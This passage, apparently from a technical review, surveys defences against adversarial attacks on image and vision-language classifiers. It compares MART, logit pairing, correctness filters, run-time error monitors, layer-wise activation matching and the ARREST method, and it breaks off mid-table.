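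Wang, Zou and colleagues justify this by considering what stability adds when the clean answer is right and when it is wrong. When it is right, keeping the same answer means giving the right one, so a stability penalty mostly repeats the classification loss. When it is wrong, the network already fails without an attack, so training it to classify the attacked image correctly may be too hard, and stability is an easier goal.

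This reasoning doesn't carry over well to activation matching. An activation contains much more information than a label, so matching on a correctly classified image can add information that the label doesn't provide. MART's reference also changes during training, so the network isn't permanently tied to its early mistakes. Even in MART, the two terms can conflict. *A3T* (2022) describes MART as surrounding a misclassified image with new samples of both the true class and the wrongly predicted one.

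In the ablation with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, removing the weight $1 - p_y(x)$, the KL term, or both significantly reduced robustness. The weight helped throughout training, while the KL term mainly reduced overfitting after epoch 80. Replacing BCE with ordinary cross-entropy also lowered robustness substantially, so part of MART's advantage does not come from how it treats misclassified images.

Wang, Zou and colleagues also applied the weighted penalty to 0%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training images, and robustness rose steadily with the share. Because they chose the images at random, this shows only that the penalty helps, though they take it as evidence for treating correctly and incorrectly classified examples differently. Removing the weight tests this distinction better, but it also strengthens the penalty overall because the weight is always below 1.

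MART's advantage over TRADES depends on the attack. In the original tests with WideResNet-34-10, MART reached 58.6% accuracy under twenty-step PGD and TRADES reached 56.4%, with nearly equal clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues retested both methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 in *Robust Alignment*. MART again led under PGD, 53.6% to 52.1%, but trailed under AutoAttack, 46.7% to 47.6%. Ordinary adversarial training also scored 46.7% under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy was five points higher than MART's. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, MART beat TRADES under AutoAttack by at most about one point, but its clean accuracy was 3 to 7 points lower.

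The exact weighting of the stability penalty may also matter less than the ablation suggests. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) put a different per-image weight on MART's KL term and found little effect.

Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) instead applies a hard rule, training on attacked versions of correctly classified images and clean versions of misclassified ones. In *Robust Alignment*'s comparison on CIFAR-10, MMA had 85.5% clean accuracy but only 37.2% under AutoAttack, while AWP had 81.1% and 50.1%. MMA also varies the size of the perturbation from image to image, so its treatment of misclassified images may not be the cause of its lower robustness. But the result is consistent with the drastic drop in robustness that Wang, Zou and colleagues found when they left misclassified images unperturbed. A correctness filter should therefore remove only the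 target for a misclassified image and keep the attacked image in training with its label.

### Adaptive Adversarial Logits Pairing

Wu, Sang and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Adversarial Logits Pairing*, weight the stability penalty in the opposite direction from MART. They started from adversarial logit pairing, which penalizes the squared distance between a network's class scores on clean and attacked images. A targeted attack in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) had already reduced the original version's accuracy to 0.6%. Wu, Sang and colleagues trained a network with logit pairing and compared two groups of test images. The network classified the consistent group correctly with and without an attack, and the inconsistent group correctly only without one.

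On CIFAR-10, the average probability of the correct class on clean images was 89.5% in the consistent group and 59.9% in the inconsistent group. The pairing loss was 0.52 in the consistent group, where it fell during training, and 2.74 in the inconsistent group, where it rose. Wu and colleagues conclude that the pairing target fits the inconsistent images badly and hinders learning to classify them.

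The difference in pairing loss is weak evidence for this because the images were sorted by final outcome, and an image whose answer changes under attack will almost always have a large gap between its clean and attacked scores. The difference in clean confidence is more informative, since the sorting doesn't require it. A hard correctness filter would keep all the inconsistent images, because their clean answers are right.

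Their solution is to multiply the pairing loss for each image by $p_y(x)$, the probability the network assigns to the correct class on the clean image. The table shows how strongly each of four rules would apply a stability or matching penalty to three images. The network classifies the clean versions of the first two correctly and the third incorrectly.

| Rule | $p_y = 0.95$, right | $p_y = 0.60$, right | $p_y = 0.10$, wrong |
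|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness filter | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Adaptive Adversarial Logits Pairing | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| MART | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Wu and colleagues' full method also changes which neurons the network uses during training, but they tested the weighting separately. Compared with ordinary logit pairing, the weighting raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 48.6% to 49.7% on CIFAR-10, from 34.2% to 39.9% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and from 94.5% to 95.9% on MNIST. Clean accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.6 points. The weighting also weakens the pairing loss overall, but this probably doesn't explain the improvement, because a stronger pairing loss gave more robustness on SVHN.

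These results need some caution. Wu and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack, which came out the same year, and they report two accuracies, 44.8% and 31.2%, for what appears to be the same SVHN network under the same ten-step attack. On CIFAR-10, TRADES did better than the weighted pairing, with 52.3% accuracy under 100-step PGD.

MART and Adaptive Adversarial Logits Pairing report gains from opposite rules for weighting images. Both use the network's current outputs as targets and have a classification loss that can correct those outputs. In that setting, the evidence doesn't settle which images should get more weight. The argument for excluding misclassified images is stronger when the reference is frozen, because a wrong target then stays wrong throughout training.

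### Filtering a teacher's answers

*Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge* (Park and Min, 2024) uses a separate, already robust teacher as the reference and sorts training images by whether the teacher classifies the clean version correctly. If it does, the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities on an attacked version. If it doesn't, the student trains only on the clean version, and the method corrects the target by swapping the teacher's probabilities for the predicted class and the true class. For example, if the teacher gives an image of a dog 60% for "cat" and 30% for "dog", the student's target is 60% for "dog" and 30% for "cat". The method makes the same swap when the teacher misclassifies an attacked image.

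In their ablation, this split substantially improved results, but the method matches only outputs. Hidden activations don't have a separate entry for each class, so the swap has no equivalent in activation matching. The simplest alternative is to drop the target.

Another option comes from *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (2021), which treats a teacher's guidance as totally unreliable when the teacher misclassifies both the clean and the attacked image. The student can then match its own output on the clean image. In activation matching, this would mean taking targets from the frozen reference's activations for images it classifies correctly, and from the adapted model's current clean activations for the rest. If the task loss later corrects the adapted model's prediction on a clean image, the target improves too.

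### Run-time monitors that use correct examples as the standard

Some engineers already use activations from correctly classified data as a standard for detecting errors, rather than for training. A run-time monitor checks a trained network and raises an alarm when an answer looks unreliable. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built an early monitor by running the training data through the network again and storing simplified activation patterns. It raises an alarm if a new input produces a pattern unlike any of the stored ones.

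Later monitors differ in which examples they record. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes a procedure that uses the whole training set. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) describes a monitor that records patterns from both correct and incorrect classifications.

SafetyCage has an explicit correctness filter. Johnsen and Remonato (2024), in *SafetyCage*, take the training images that a network classifies correctly and, for each class, calculate the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the values that its neurons compute before the nonlinear function. For a new input with values $z$, they use the mean and covariance of the predicted class to calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance:

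$$U = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu).$$

This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the correct examples vary little. If $U$ is unusually large for the predicted class, the monitor flags the answer. Johnsen and Remonato tried several combinations of layers, and the last hidden layer alone worked about as well as any.

On MNIST, where the network was 98% accurate, SafetyCage flagged 117 of the 196 wrong answers (60%) and 526 of the right ones (5.4%), so most of its alarms were false. On CIFAR-10, Johnsen and Remonato deliberately used a poor network with 49% accuracy. The activations for right and wrong answers overlapped almost completely, and the monitor did no better than random guessing. The activations of correct examples are therefore a useful standard only if the network is already good at the task.

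*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) describes SelfChecker, which compares a network's final answer with the information in earlier layers. SelfChecker runs the training data through the trained network and estimates the density of the activations for every layer and class. For a new input, it assigns each layer the class whose density is highest at that input's activation. If the classes for at least half of a selected set of layers differ from the final answer, SelfChecker raises a provisional alarm, which a second check can confirm or cancel. It uses a separate validation set to select the layers for each class.

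Averaged over ten combinations of network and dataset, SelfChecker raised alarms on 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of correct ones. Its published algorithm groups the training images by their true label without checking the network's predictions, so a truck that the network mistakes for a car still contributes to the density for trucks. This probably makes little difference when the network gets few training images wrong, but SelfChecker's results aren't evidence for filtering out misclassified examples.

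One of its examples suggests that a correctness filter can be too coarse. A network with three convolutional layers labelled a handwritten 6 as a 1. The first layer implied a 1, but the second and third implied a 6, so the network switched back to 1 only near the end. A filter based on the final answer would discard the targets from all three layers, including the two that implied the correct class.

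*SENA* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) keeps only the most typical activations from correctly classified examples as its standard, which removes unusual examples that the network happened to get right. It uses the activations of wrong answers to set the alarm threshold.

### Limits of the filter

The filter removes very few examples when the reference model fits its training set almost perfectly, which is common. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* that deep networks tend to fit the whole training set even when its labels are random. Suppose a network has 99.9% accuracy on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and 95% on new images. The filter rejects 50 training images, but the network would get about 2,500 of 50,000 comparable new images wrong. It has presumably memorized most of the difficult training images, and their activations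 may be poor targets even though they lead to the right label. If a training label is wrong and the network has memorized it, the filter accepts a target for the wrong class.

Held-out data makes the check stricter. Johnsen and Remonato suggest building SafetyCage from test images instead of training images, because a network is overconfident on data it was trained on, but they left the experiment for later. For activation matching, one could train five copies of the original network, each on four fifths of the data, and use each copy to check the images it wasn't trained on. This uses the whole training set but requires five extra training runs. Using a separate held-out set to supply the targets takes less compute but leaves fewer targets, and those images can no longer be used for a fair test.

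A right answer can also depend on a misleading cue. A network may recognize cows by the grass around them, and the filter would accept its activations on images of cows in fields. A similar problem arises if the clean answer depends on one of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found. The matching loss then trains the adapted model to reproduce that feature's clean effect even after an attack has reversed the feature.

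Lee and Chung (2026) found in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* that correct targets can hurt when the student can't learn the example robustly. They trained 60 networks of each architecture using six robust training methods, and counted the training images that none of the 60 learned to classify robustly. The count was 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. Larger networks could learn many of the images that smaller ones couldn't, so the labels alone can't be the problem.

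To explain the harm, Lee and Chung analysed a two-layer student that can't detect one of the features its teacher uses. If the teacher gives a confident answer based on that feature, the student can reduce its loss only by memorizing random noise in the individual training images. The memorized noise eventually overpowers the feature the student did learn, and robustness on new data falls. If the teacher is uncertain about those images, memorizing the noise does little to reduce the student's loss. In experiments on real images, a teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images was also a strong indicator of how robust its student became.

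Their students match output probabilities and their teachers are robust networks, so the result may not apply fully to activation matching. But the problem could be worse for activation matching, because a normally trained reference model will classify nearly all of these training images correctly and confidently, so they will pass the filter.

When the filter rejects many images, it can skew the data. Suppose a dataset has 500 cats and 500 ships, and the reference model gets 80% of the cats and 98% of the ships right. The filter keeps 400 cats and 490 ships. Multiplying the matching loss by 1.25 for cats and 1.02 for ships restores the class balance, but the remaining cats are still the easy ones. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021) raises a related fairness concern, that methods which weight examples differently don't treat individuals equally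 during training.

Soft weighting avoids a sharp cutoff by replacing $m(x,y)$ with the reference model's probability for the correct class. A borderline cat image would then get a reduced weight instead of full weight or none. Wu and colleagues weight examples this way, but with the current network's probability. Memorization limits soft weighting too, because a network that has memorized an image usually gives the image's label a high probability.

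Without labels, the only way to judge whether the network's answer is correct is by its confidence, which is a poor guide. Xiao and colleagues found that a VGG-16 network gave more than 70% probability to its chosen class in 75% of its wrong answers on CIFAR-10.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a correctness filter in activation matching. That would require training the same method with and without the filter, and neither AR-AT nor TransferBreaker uses such a filter. The separate test of the weighting by Wu and colleagues comes closest, but it uses class scores, a moving reference and soft weights. A fair experiment would also include a run that drops the same number of targets at random, because any filter weakens the matching loss overall.

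If the reference model has 99.9% training accuracy, the filter changes only one target in a thousand, so its effect would probably be too small to measure. The filter should matter more when the reference model makes many errors on the training data, as the public Wav2Vec2 model did on Polish speech.

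## Which layers to match, and how to measure distance

Activation matching requires choosing which layers training may change and, separately, which layers' activations the loss compares. A loss that compares activations only at the last hidden layer can still change the first layer's weights, because gradients propagate back through the network.

### The last layer, a few layers or all of them

Matching only the last hidden layer constrains the activations closest to the output and leaves all the earlier layers free to learn a new, more robust computation. The drawback is that it guides training only weakly, because many different internal computations give the right final activations on the training images, and some of them won't work on other images.

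Adding targets at earlier layers leaves the network fewer ways to meet them all. If the later layers are frozen, an exact match at a middle layer makes every later activation match too. In practice, matches are inexact and later layers can amplify the difference, so a late target is still useful.

Matching every layer gives the most control over the computation, but it leaves the network the least room to learn a new one. It also requires the first layer to remove the perturbation, before the network has done much processing.

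Among existing methods, ARREST (Suzuki et al.) matches one late layer, AR-AT matches several layers, and Drift-TTA (Sabour et al.) matches every block from the first one with an adapter to the end of the network.

### Retraining early or late blocks

In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) tested which parts of a network have to change for it to become robust. They divided VGG and ResNet classifiers into six modules each and trained them either normally or adversarially. They then reset all the modules before or after a cut-off point and retrained them with the other method, keeping the rest frozen.

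On CIFAR-10, networks were robust to 200-step PGD only if their early modules had been adversarially trained. Adversarially retraining only the late modules of a normal network did not make it robust. Retraining the first two modules of a robust network with normal training removed its robustness but barely changed its clean accuracy. In a finer-grained test on ResNet-18, the largest gain came from the first layer, with little further gain after the seventh.

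Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that retraining the early layers is both necessary and sufficient. Their ImageNet results support necessity better than sufficiency, because the middle modules of ResNet-50 also mattered a lot. The ImageNet experiment used single-step adversarial training, so it isn't perfectly comparable with the CIFAR-10 results.

These results concern which layers training is allowed to update, so they are not evidence against comparing activations at a late layer, as long as the early layers can still learn.

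*Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) describes a method that freezes the encoder and trains only a projection head on top, using the squared distance between clean and attacked embeddings. The paper reports that clean accuracy stays the same or improves. Siddiqui and Breuel's findings suggest that training only the end of the network can give only limited robustness against an attacker who has access to the whole network.

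### Where the activation gap appears

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024), in *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, measured the gap between clean and attacked activations in two normally trained CIFAR-10 networks. They attacked only images that the network classified correctly, and used t-SNE to plot each layer's activations in two dimensions. They counted a clean image and its attacked version as overlapping if the two were closer in the plot than the clean image was to the nearest clean image of another class.

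In the first layers of WideResNet-28-10, almost all pairs overlapped. Overlap dropped most sharply in the last of the network's three groups of blocks. With a budget of 8/255, almost no pairs overlapped after that group's first block. In the other network, DENSER, which came from an automated design search, overlap fell at one early layer, returned to nearly 1, and then dropped to zero near the end. A large gap at one layer therefore doesn't always persist in later layers.

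Siddiqui and Breuel also used t-SNE but found substantial differences after the first block. They looked at whether clean and attacked activations form separate clusters, while Valentim and colleagues looked at whether an attacked image has moved as far as another class. A small shift shared by all attacked images could separate the clusters long before any image comes near another class. t-SNE also distorts distances, so neither result gives the true size of the gap between clean and attacked activations.

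Both studies found larger differences in later layers, which is consistent with the network amplifying small early changes. But amplification alone doesn't explain why retraining only late layers fails, because halving any one factor in the bound $K_1K_2\cdots K_L$ on total stretching halves the bound, whether the layer is early or late. A likelier explanation is that the frozen early layers give attacked images activations that the later layers can't classify consistently.

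### CLAT: choosing layers by how much they amplify

CLAT selects layers by measuring this amplification. Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT*, define the weakness of layer $i$ and its criticality as

$$\mathcal{W}_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big\|a_i(x+\delta)-a_i(x)\big\|_2\Big], \qquad C_i = \frac{\mathcal{W}_i}{\mathcal{W}_{i-1}},$$

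where $N_i$ is the number of entries in the activation. A layer is critical if the gap is much larger after it than before it. Finding the worst perturbation separately for each layer would be slow, so CLAT uses one PGD attack on the network's output for all of them. Ten images are enough for a stable ranking.

CLAT then trains only the most critical layers, about 5% of the total, and freezes the others. It selects the layers again every ten epochs. Its loss is the ordinary classification loss plus the unsquared distance between clean and attacked activations at the chosen layers. Of the four recurring features, CLAT lacks the correctness filter. It does use the model's own activations as targets during training and, in most of the networks tested, matches several layers. The targets are the current model's clean activations, so nothing keeps the network close to a frozen original.

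Gopal and colleagues say that CLAT trains fewer than 4% of the parameters, but their figures range from 0.6% for VGG-19 to 5.2% for ResNet-18. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. In the last three columns, CLAT fine-tunes different layers after an initial period of adversarial training.

| Network | Adversarial training only | Most critical layers | Least critical layers | Random layers |
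|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 47.56 | 49.91 | 48.81 | 39.81 |
| ResNet-50 | 46.22 | 49.45 | 47.10 | 40.29 |
| ResNet-18 | 40.48 | 42.86 | 40.91 | 33.50 |

Choosing the most critical layers instead of the least critical ones adds 1.1 to 2.4 points. The gain over random layers is much larger but hard to interpret. Random layers should score somewhere between the most and least critical ones, yet they scored 7 to 9 points below the least critical. Something else probably differed between those runs.

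The critical layers can be early or late in the network. At the start of fine-tuning, CLAT chose layer 9 in VGG-19, layer 11 in ResNet-18 and layers 34, 41 and 48 in ResNet-50. It later switched to layer 4 in ResNet-18. Keeping the same layers throughout fine-tuning lowered ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack to 46.08%, slightly below the result of adversarial training alone.

This conflicts less with Siddiqui and Breuel than it seems to. Most of the CLAT results come from networks that had already had all their layers adversarially trained for 50 or more epochs, so the early layers may already have changed as much as they need to. When Gopal and colleagues started from normally trained networks, ResNet-50 reached only 35.7% accuracy under attack.

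The criticality index is also biased toward layers that reduce the number of activation entries. If every entry of an activation shifts by $s$, the Euclidean distance is $s\sqrt{N_i}$, and dividing by $N_i$ leaves $s/\sqrt{N_i}$. A layer that reduces the number of entries to a quarter therefore gets a criticality of 2 even if the shift per entry stays the same. Dividing by $\sqrt{N_i}$ instead would avoid this. The first layer has no predecessor, so its index is its weakness, which isn't comparable with the ratios for the other layers.

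### Swapping layers between CLIP models

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence for early layers. It studies CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, and two adversarially fine-tuned versions of it, TeCoA and FARE. FARE is an activation-matching method. It trains the image encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same final embedding as the original CLIP gives the clean image.

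To compare layers, Nie and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be two layers' activations on the same $n$ images. CKA first computes the dot products between all pairs of images, $K = XX^\top$ and $M = YY^\top$, and then measures how well the two sets agree:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHMH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KHKH)\,\mathrm{tr}(MHMH)}}, \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top.$$

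Multiplying by $H$ removes the averages. CKA doesn't change when one network's activations are rotated or rescaled, so it avoids the problem cosine similarity has with separately trained networks.

The first block of the robust models had little similarity to any layer of the original CLIP. The original's early blocks were most similar to roughly the third to sixth blocks of the robust models. The robust models seem to use their first block to suppress perturbations and do the usual early processing afterwards. A loss that matches each layer to the same-numbered layer in the original would penalize this delay.

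Nie and colleagues then replaced the original CLIP's layers with FARE's, one after another, starting at the input. On Caltech256, a set of object photographs, accuracy under attack at 4/255 rose from 0% to 55.0% when they replaced only the embedding layer, which turns image patches into vectors. Also replacing the first attention module raised it to 80.7%, and further replacements added little. On Flowers102, a set of flower photographs that FARE hadn't trained on, replacing deeper layers gradually lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

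FARE's embedding layer passes on more of an image's coarse patterns and less of its fine detail, where much of the adversarial noise is. Its first attention module gives nearly the same output for any image. Nie and colleagues compared the module's output on a plain white image with its output on ordinary images and found an average cosine similarity of 0.95, against 0.37 in the original CLIP.

R-Adapt imitates both effects by blurring the input slightly and either adding a fixed vector to the first attention output or replacing that output with a fixed vector. The rest of CLIP stays frozen. The best version, which learned its fixed vector from 2,000 attacked images, averaged 67.0% clean accuracy over 16 datasets, compared with 69.8% for the original CLIP and 56.2% for FARE.

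The robust accuracies are less convincing. Nie and colleagues report the same averages for AutoAttack as for one of its four attacks, an improved PGD. Ordinary PGD reduced the accuracy of a training-free version of R-Adapt to 39.2%, below the 48.4% listed for AutoAttack. TeCoA's accuracy under PGD fell only from 48.7% to 48.4% when the attack budget grew from 1/255 to 4/255, which suggests that the attacks were weak.

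A weak attack could make early layers look more important than they are. Early layers can filter out noise that an attacker made without accounting for them, but an attacker can also optimize noise to pass through them. The layer-swapping result agrees with Siddiqui and Breuel, so its general direction is probably right, but the percentages may be too high.

### Corruptions give a different picture

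Fine-tuning on corrupted images seems to change later processing more than earlier processing. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of ViT-B/16 on 10,000 ImageNet images with either blur or random noise. They used no adversarial examples, despite the title. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. Neither kind of training helped with the other corruption, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

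To see where the improvement arose, they applied the final classifier to every layer's activations. The models trained on the strongest corruption assigned the correct class about the same probability as the original model in the early layers, then a higher one in the middle-to-late layers.

To check whether clean and blurred images had become more similar inside the network, they also trained sparse autoencoders on activations near the end of each model. These autoencoders break activations down into a small number of active features. Clean and blurred images were almost as similar before fine-tuning as after, so the model apparently gained about ten points of accuracy without narrowing the activation gap. But they compared the vectors of individual image patches, while ViT-B/16 classifies from a separate vector called the class token, where the gap could have shrunk.

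### Clean and perturbed comparisons at early layers

If robustness requires changing the early layers, a penalty that keeps their activations unchanged might prevent it. The penalty's effect depends on whether it compares the original model and the one being trained on clean or perturbed inputs.

A single weight in the first layer shows the difference. Suppose the original model multiplies an input $x$ by $w$, and the adapted model multiplies it by $w'$. Let $x$ have variance $s^2$ across images, and let the perturbation $\delta$ be random noise with variance $d^2$, both with mean zero. The two matching losses are

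$$\text{clean: } \mathbb{E}\big[(w'x - wx)^2\big] = (w'-w)^2 s^2,$$

$$\text{perturbed: } \mathbb{E}\big[(w'(x+\delta) - wx)^2\big] = (w'-w)^2 s^2 + w'^2 d^2.$$

The clean loss is lowest when $w' = w$, so it opposes any change. The perturbed loss is lowest at

$$w' = w\,\frac{s^2}{s^2+d^2}.$$

Photographs vary much more in their coarse patterns than in their fine detail. With $d^2 = 1$, a coarse pattern with $s^2 = 100$ keeps 99% of its weight, while a fine detail with $s^2 = 1$ keeps half. Matching on perturbed inputs therefore produces a filter much like the one in FARE's embedding layer. Adding the clean loss with equal weight would weaken the filter, so the fine detail would keep two thirds of its weight. Real attacks are harder to filter than this random noise because the attacker can adapt to $w'$.

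The filter can't match the target exactly, and it reduces the perturbed loss for the fine detail only from $w^2$ to $0.5w^2$. Later layers could remove more of the perturbation by comparing different parts of the image, but a large penalty on the first layer makes training concentrate on a mismatch that this layer can't eliminate.

Perturbed targets could also rule out other robust solutions. FARE's first attention module gives almost the same output for every image, while the original CLIP's output varies. A strong matching loss at that layer would penalize FARE's solution heavily, even on perturbed inputs. FARE could reach that solution because its loss compares only the final embedding.

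But a model can be robust even when some of its internal processing is constrained. TGA, another fine-tuned version of CLIP, was trained to keep its attention similar to the original model's. In tests by Nie and colleagues, TGA averaged 56.3% clean accuracy and 50.2% under attack, while TeCoA, which has no such constraint, averaged 49.6% and 48.2%. This doesn't settle the question for early layers, because attention is only one part of the computation and the attacks may have been weak.

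Matching a late layer on perturbed inputs also helps preserve clean activations. In the ablation by Suzuki and colleagues, adding this matching to adversarial fine-tuning raised the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned networks' clean activations from 0.753 to 0.894. A reasonable default is therefore to match later layers on perturbed inputs and give the first layers little or no weight.

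### Euclidean and angular distance

For two activations $u$ and $v$, the squared Euclidean distance is the sum of the squared differences between their entries:

$$\|u-v\|_2^2 = \sum_i (u_i - v_i)^2.$$

Angular distance depends only on direction. A common version is one minus the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the vectors:

$$d_{\text{ang}}(u,v) = 1-\cos\theta = 1 - \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}.$$

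The two measures are related by

$$\|u-v\|_2^2 = \big(\|u\|_2-\|v\|_2\big)^2 + 2\,\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2\,(1-\cos\theta).$$

The first part is the difference in length and the second is the difference in direction. The vectors $(2,0)$ and $(1,0)$ have a squared Euclidean distance of 1 but an angular distance of 0. If each vector contains the scores of two classes, the first class has the higher score in both, but its lead is half as large in the second vector. Angular distance does not penalize this loss of confidence, even though the smaller lead makes the answer easier to overturn.

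ARREST uses angular distance, although Suzuki and colleagues found that mean squared error also works well. Their formula for angular distance takes the absolute value of $u \cdot v$, so two exactly opposite vectors would count as a perfect match. This does no harm if the nonlinear function before the matched layer has removed all negative values. Sabour and colleagues use the angle itself, $\arccos(\cos\theta)$, to describe how the direction of activations changes from block to block, but train with squared Euclidean distance.

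### Matching by position or after pooling

An image network usually has an activation vector for each position in the image. Matching by position compares the vectors at corresponding positions. Pooling averages the vectors over all positions before comparing, which gives a much smaller target.

Pooling can hide large changes. Suppose one entry has the values 3 and 1 at two positions in the clean image, and the perturbation swaps them to 1 and 3. The squared distance by position is $4 + 4 = 8$, but both averages are 2, so the pooled distance is zero. Ignoring position is useful if the perturbation moves an object slightly, because the activations should then move with it. For adversarial noise, which leaves objects in place, matching by position constrains the activations more tightly. With language models, added text shifts the positions of the words, so engineers must first decide which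 positions correspond.

ARREST matches activations just before the network's own pooling step and so keeps the positions. Suzuki and colleagues compared this with two smaller targets, using WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10:

| Target | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial fine-tuning only) | 87.54% | 48.74% |
| Final class scores | 87.45% | 49.62% |
| Attention map (sum over channels at each position) | 87.70% | 49.05% |
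| Full activation | 88.52% | 50.20% |

The full activation did best on both measures, but the differences are about a point or less.

Drift-TTA averages activations across tokens, leaving out the class token. Many vision transformers classify from that token, so matching the averaged activations wouldn't directly constrain the model's prediction. A separate loss term does so by matching the model's final scores.

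### Keeping one layer from dominating

A loss that sums squared distances across layers gives the most influence to layers with large activations. Suppose a perturbation turns layer A's activation by 90 degrees, from the reference $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, and lengthens layer B's by 10% without changing its direction, from the reference $(30,40)$ to $(33,44)$. The squared distance is 2 in layer A and 25 in layer B, so layer B contributes more to the loss.

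| Measure | Layer A | Layer B | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean distance | 2 | 25 | 7% |
| Squared distance ÷ squared length of reference | 2 | 0.01 | 99.5% |
| Angular distance | 1 | 0 | 100% |

With raw distances, training mostly reduces the small change in layer B. Dividing by the squared length of the reference, which is 1 for A and 2,500 for B, corrects this. Fixed layer weights of $w_A = 1$ and $w_B = 1/2500$ have the same effect. Calculating the weights from average lengths over many images is safer, because dividing by the length of a single, unusually short activation would make its loss very large.

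The distance also needs to be corrected for the number of entries in each layer. In a typical ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, an early layer has 65,536 entries and the pooled final activation has 512. If every entry shifts by 0.1, the squared distances are about 655 and 5. Taking the mean over the entries instead of the sum gives 0.01 for both. The mean wouldn't help with layers A and B, which both have two entries and differ only in scale.

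Final scores can cause the same problem when the loss includes them. CLIP multiplies its image–text similarities by a learned number called the temperature. If this number is 100, it multiplies the squared differences by 10,000. Sabour and colleagues leave it out of their loss so that the scores don't dominate the hidden layers. Every score has the same multiplier, so removing it doesn't change which class scores highest.

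Normalization puts the layers on a common scale, but giving them equal influence isn't necessarily best. Drift-TTA's loss has a separate weight for each layer, so it can also give the first layers less influence than the later ones.

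## Image classifiers fine-tuned on adversarial examples

ARREST uses activation matching to defend an image classifier. Suzuki and colleagues train a classifier normally on clean images, freeze one copy as the reference and fine-tune another copy on adversarial examples. The matching loss compares the two copies' activations at one late layer. ARREST has no correctness filter, so training images that the reference misclassifies also supply targets.

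### How ARREST works

ARREST adds a matching loss with a weight of 50 to the ordinary classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, x+\Delta, y) \;+\; 50\; d\big(a^{\theta}(x+\Delta),\ a^{0}(x)\big).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the perturbation and $d$ is the angular distance. The weight is large because angular distances are small. At an angle of 30°, the distance is 0.134, so the matching loss contributes 6.7. For comparison, a network that gives ten classes equal probability has a classification loss of 2.3.

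The perturbation normally comes from ten-step PGD, which tries to raise the classification loss and ignores the matching loss. Before perturbing an image, though, ARREST runs both networks on the clean version and measures how far the adapted network's activation has drifted from the reference. If the drift exceeds a threshold $\tau$, random noise replaces the attack:

$$\Delta = \begin{cases} \text{PGD perturbation} & \text{if } d\big(a^{\theta}(x), a^{0}(x)\big) \le \tau, \\ \text{uniform noise between } -\epsilon \text{ and } \epsilon & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

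Suppose the threshold is 30° and the reference activation is $(2, 0)$. If the clean activation has moved to $(1.8, 0.2)$, the angle is about 6° and the image gets an adversarial perturbation. If it has moved to $(1.5, 1)$, the angle is about 34° and the image gets noise.

Suzuki and colleagues call this switch noisy replay, after a technique that keeps a network from forgetting an old task by retraining it on the old data. Because a noisy image is nearly clean, the matching loss acts much like a clean-input penalty for an image that has drifted too far. Attacks on the image resume once its drift falls below the threshold.

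Lowering the threshold replaces more attacks with noise, which raises clean accuracy but reduces robustness. Suzuki and colleagues tried thresholds of 30°, 37.5° and 45° on CIFAR-10. To limit the loss of robustness, they used noisy replay only in the first ten of the twenty fine-tuning epochs.

They also tried replacing the attack with the unperturbed image. Clean accuracy stayed high, but robustness didn't improve. Their explanation is that clean and adversarial images are too different for the network to learn from both, while noisy images lie slightly closer to the adversarial ones. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from a two-dimensional plot of activations for 100 images of dogs.

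### Results and ablation

The table shows percent accuracy for WideResNet-34-10, with attacks of up to 8/255. LBGAT, an earlier method, trains a network to give attacked images the same class scores that a normally trained network gives the clean versions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.04 | 59.59 | 22.86 |
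| AWP | 85.57 | 54.04 | 60.38 | 28.86 |
| LBGAT | 88.22 | 52.18 | 70.25 | 26.73 |
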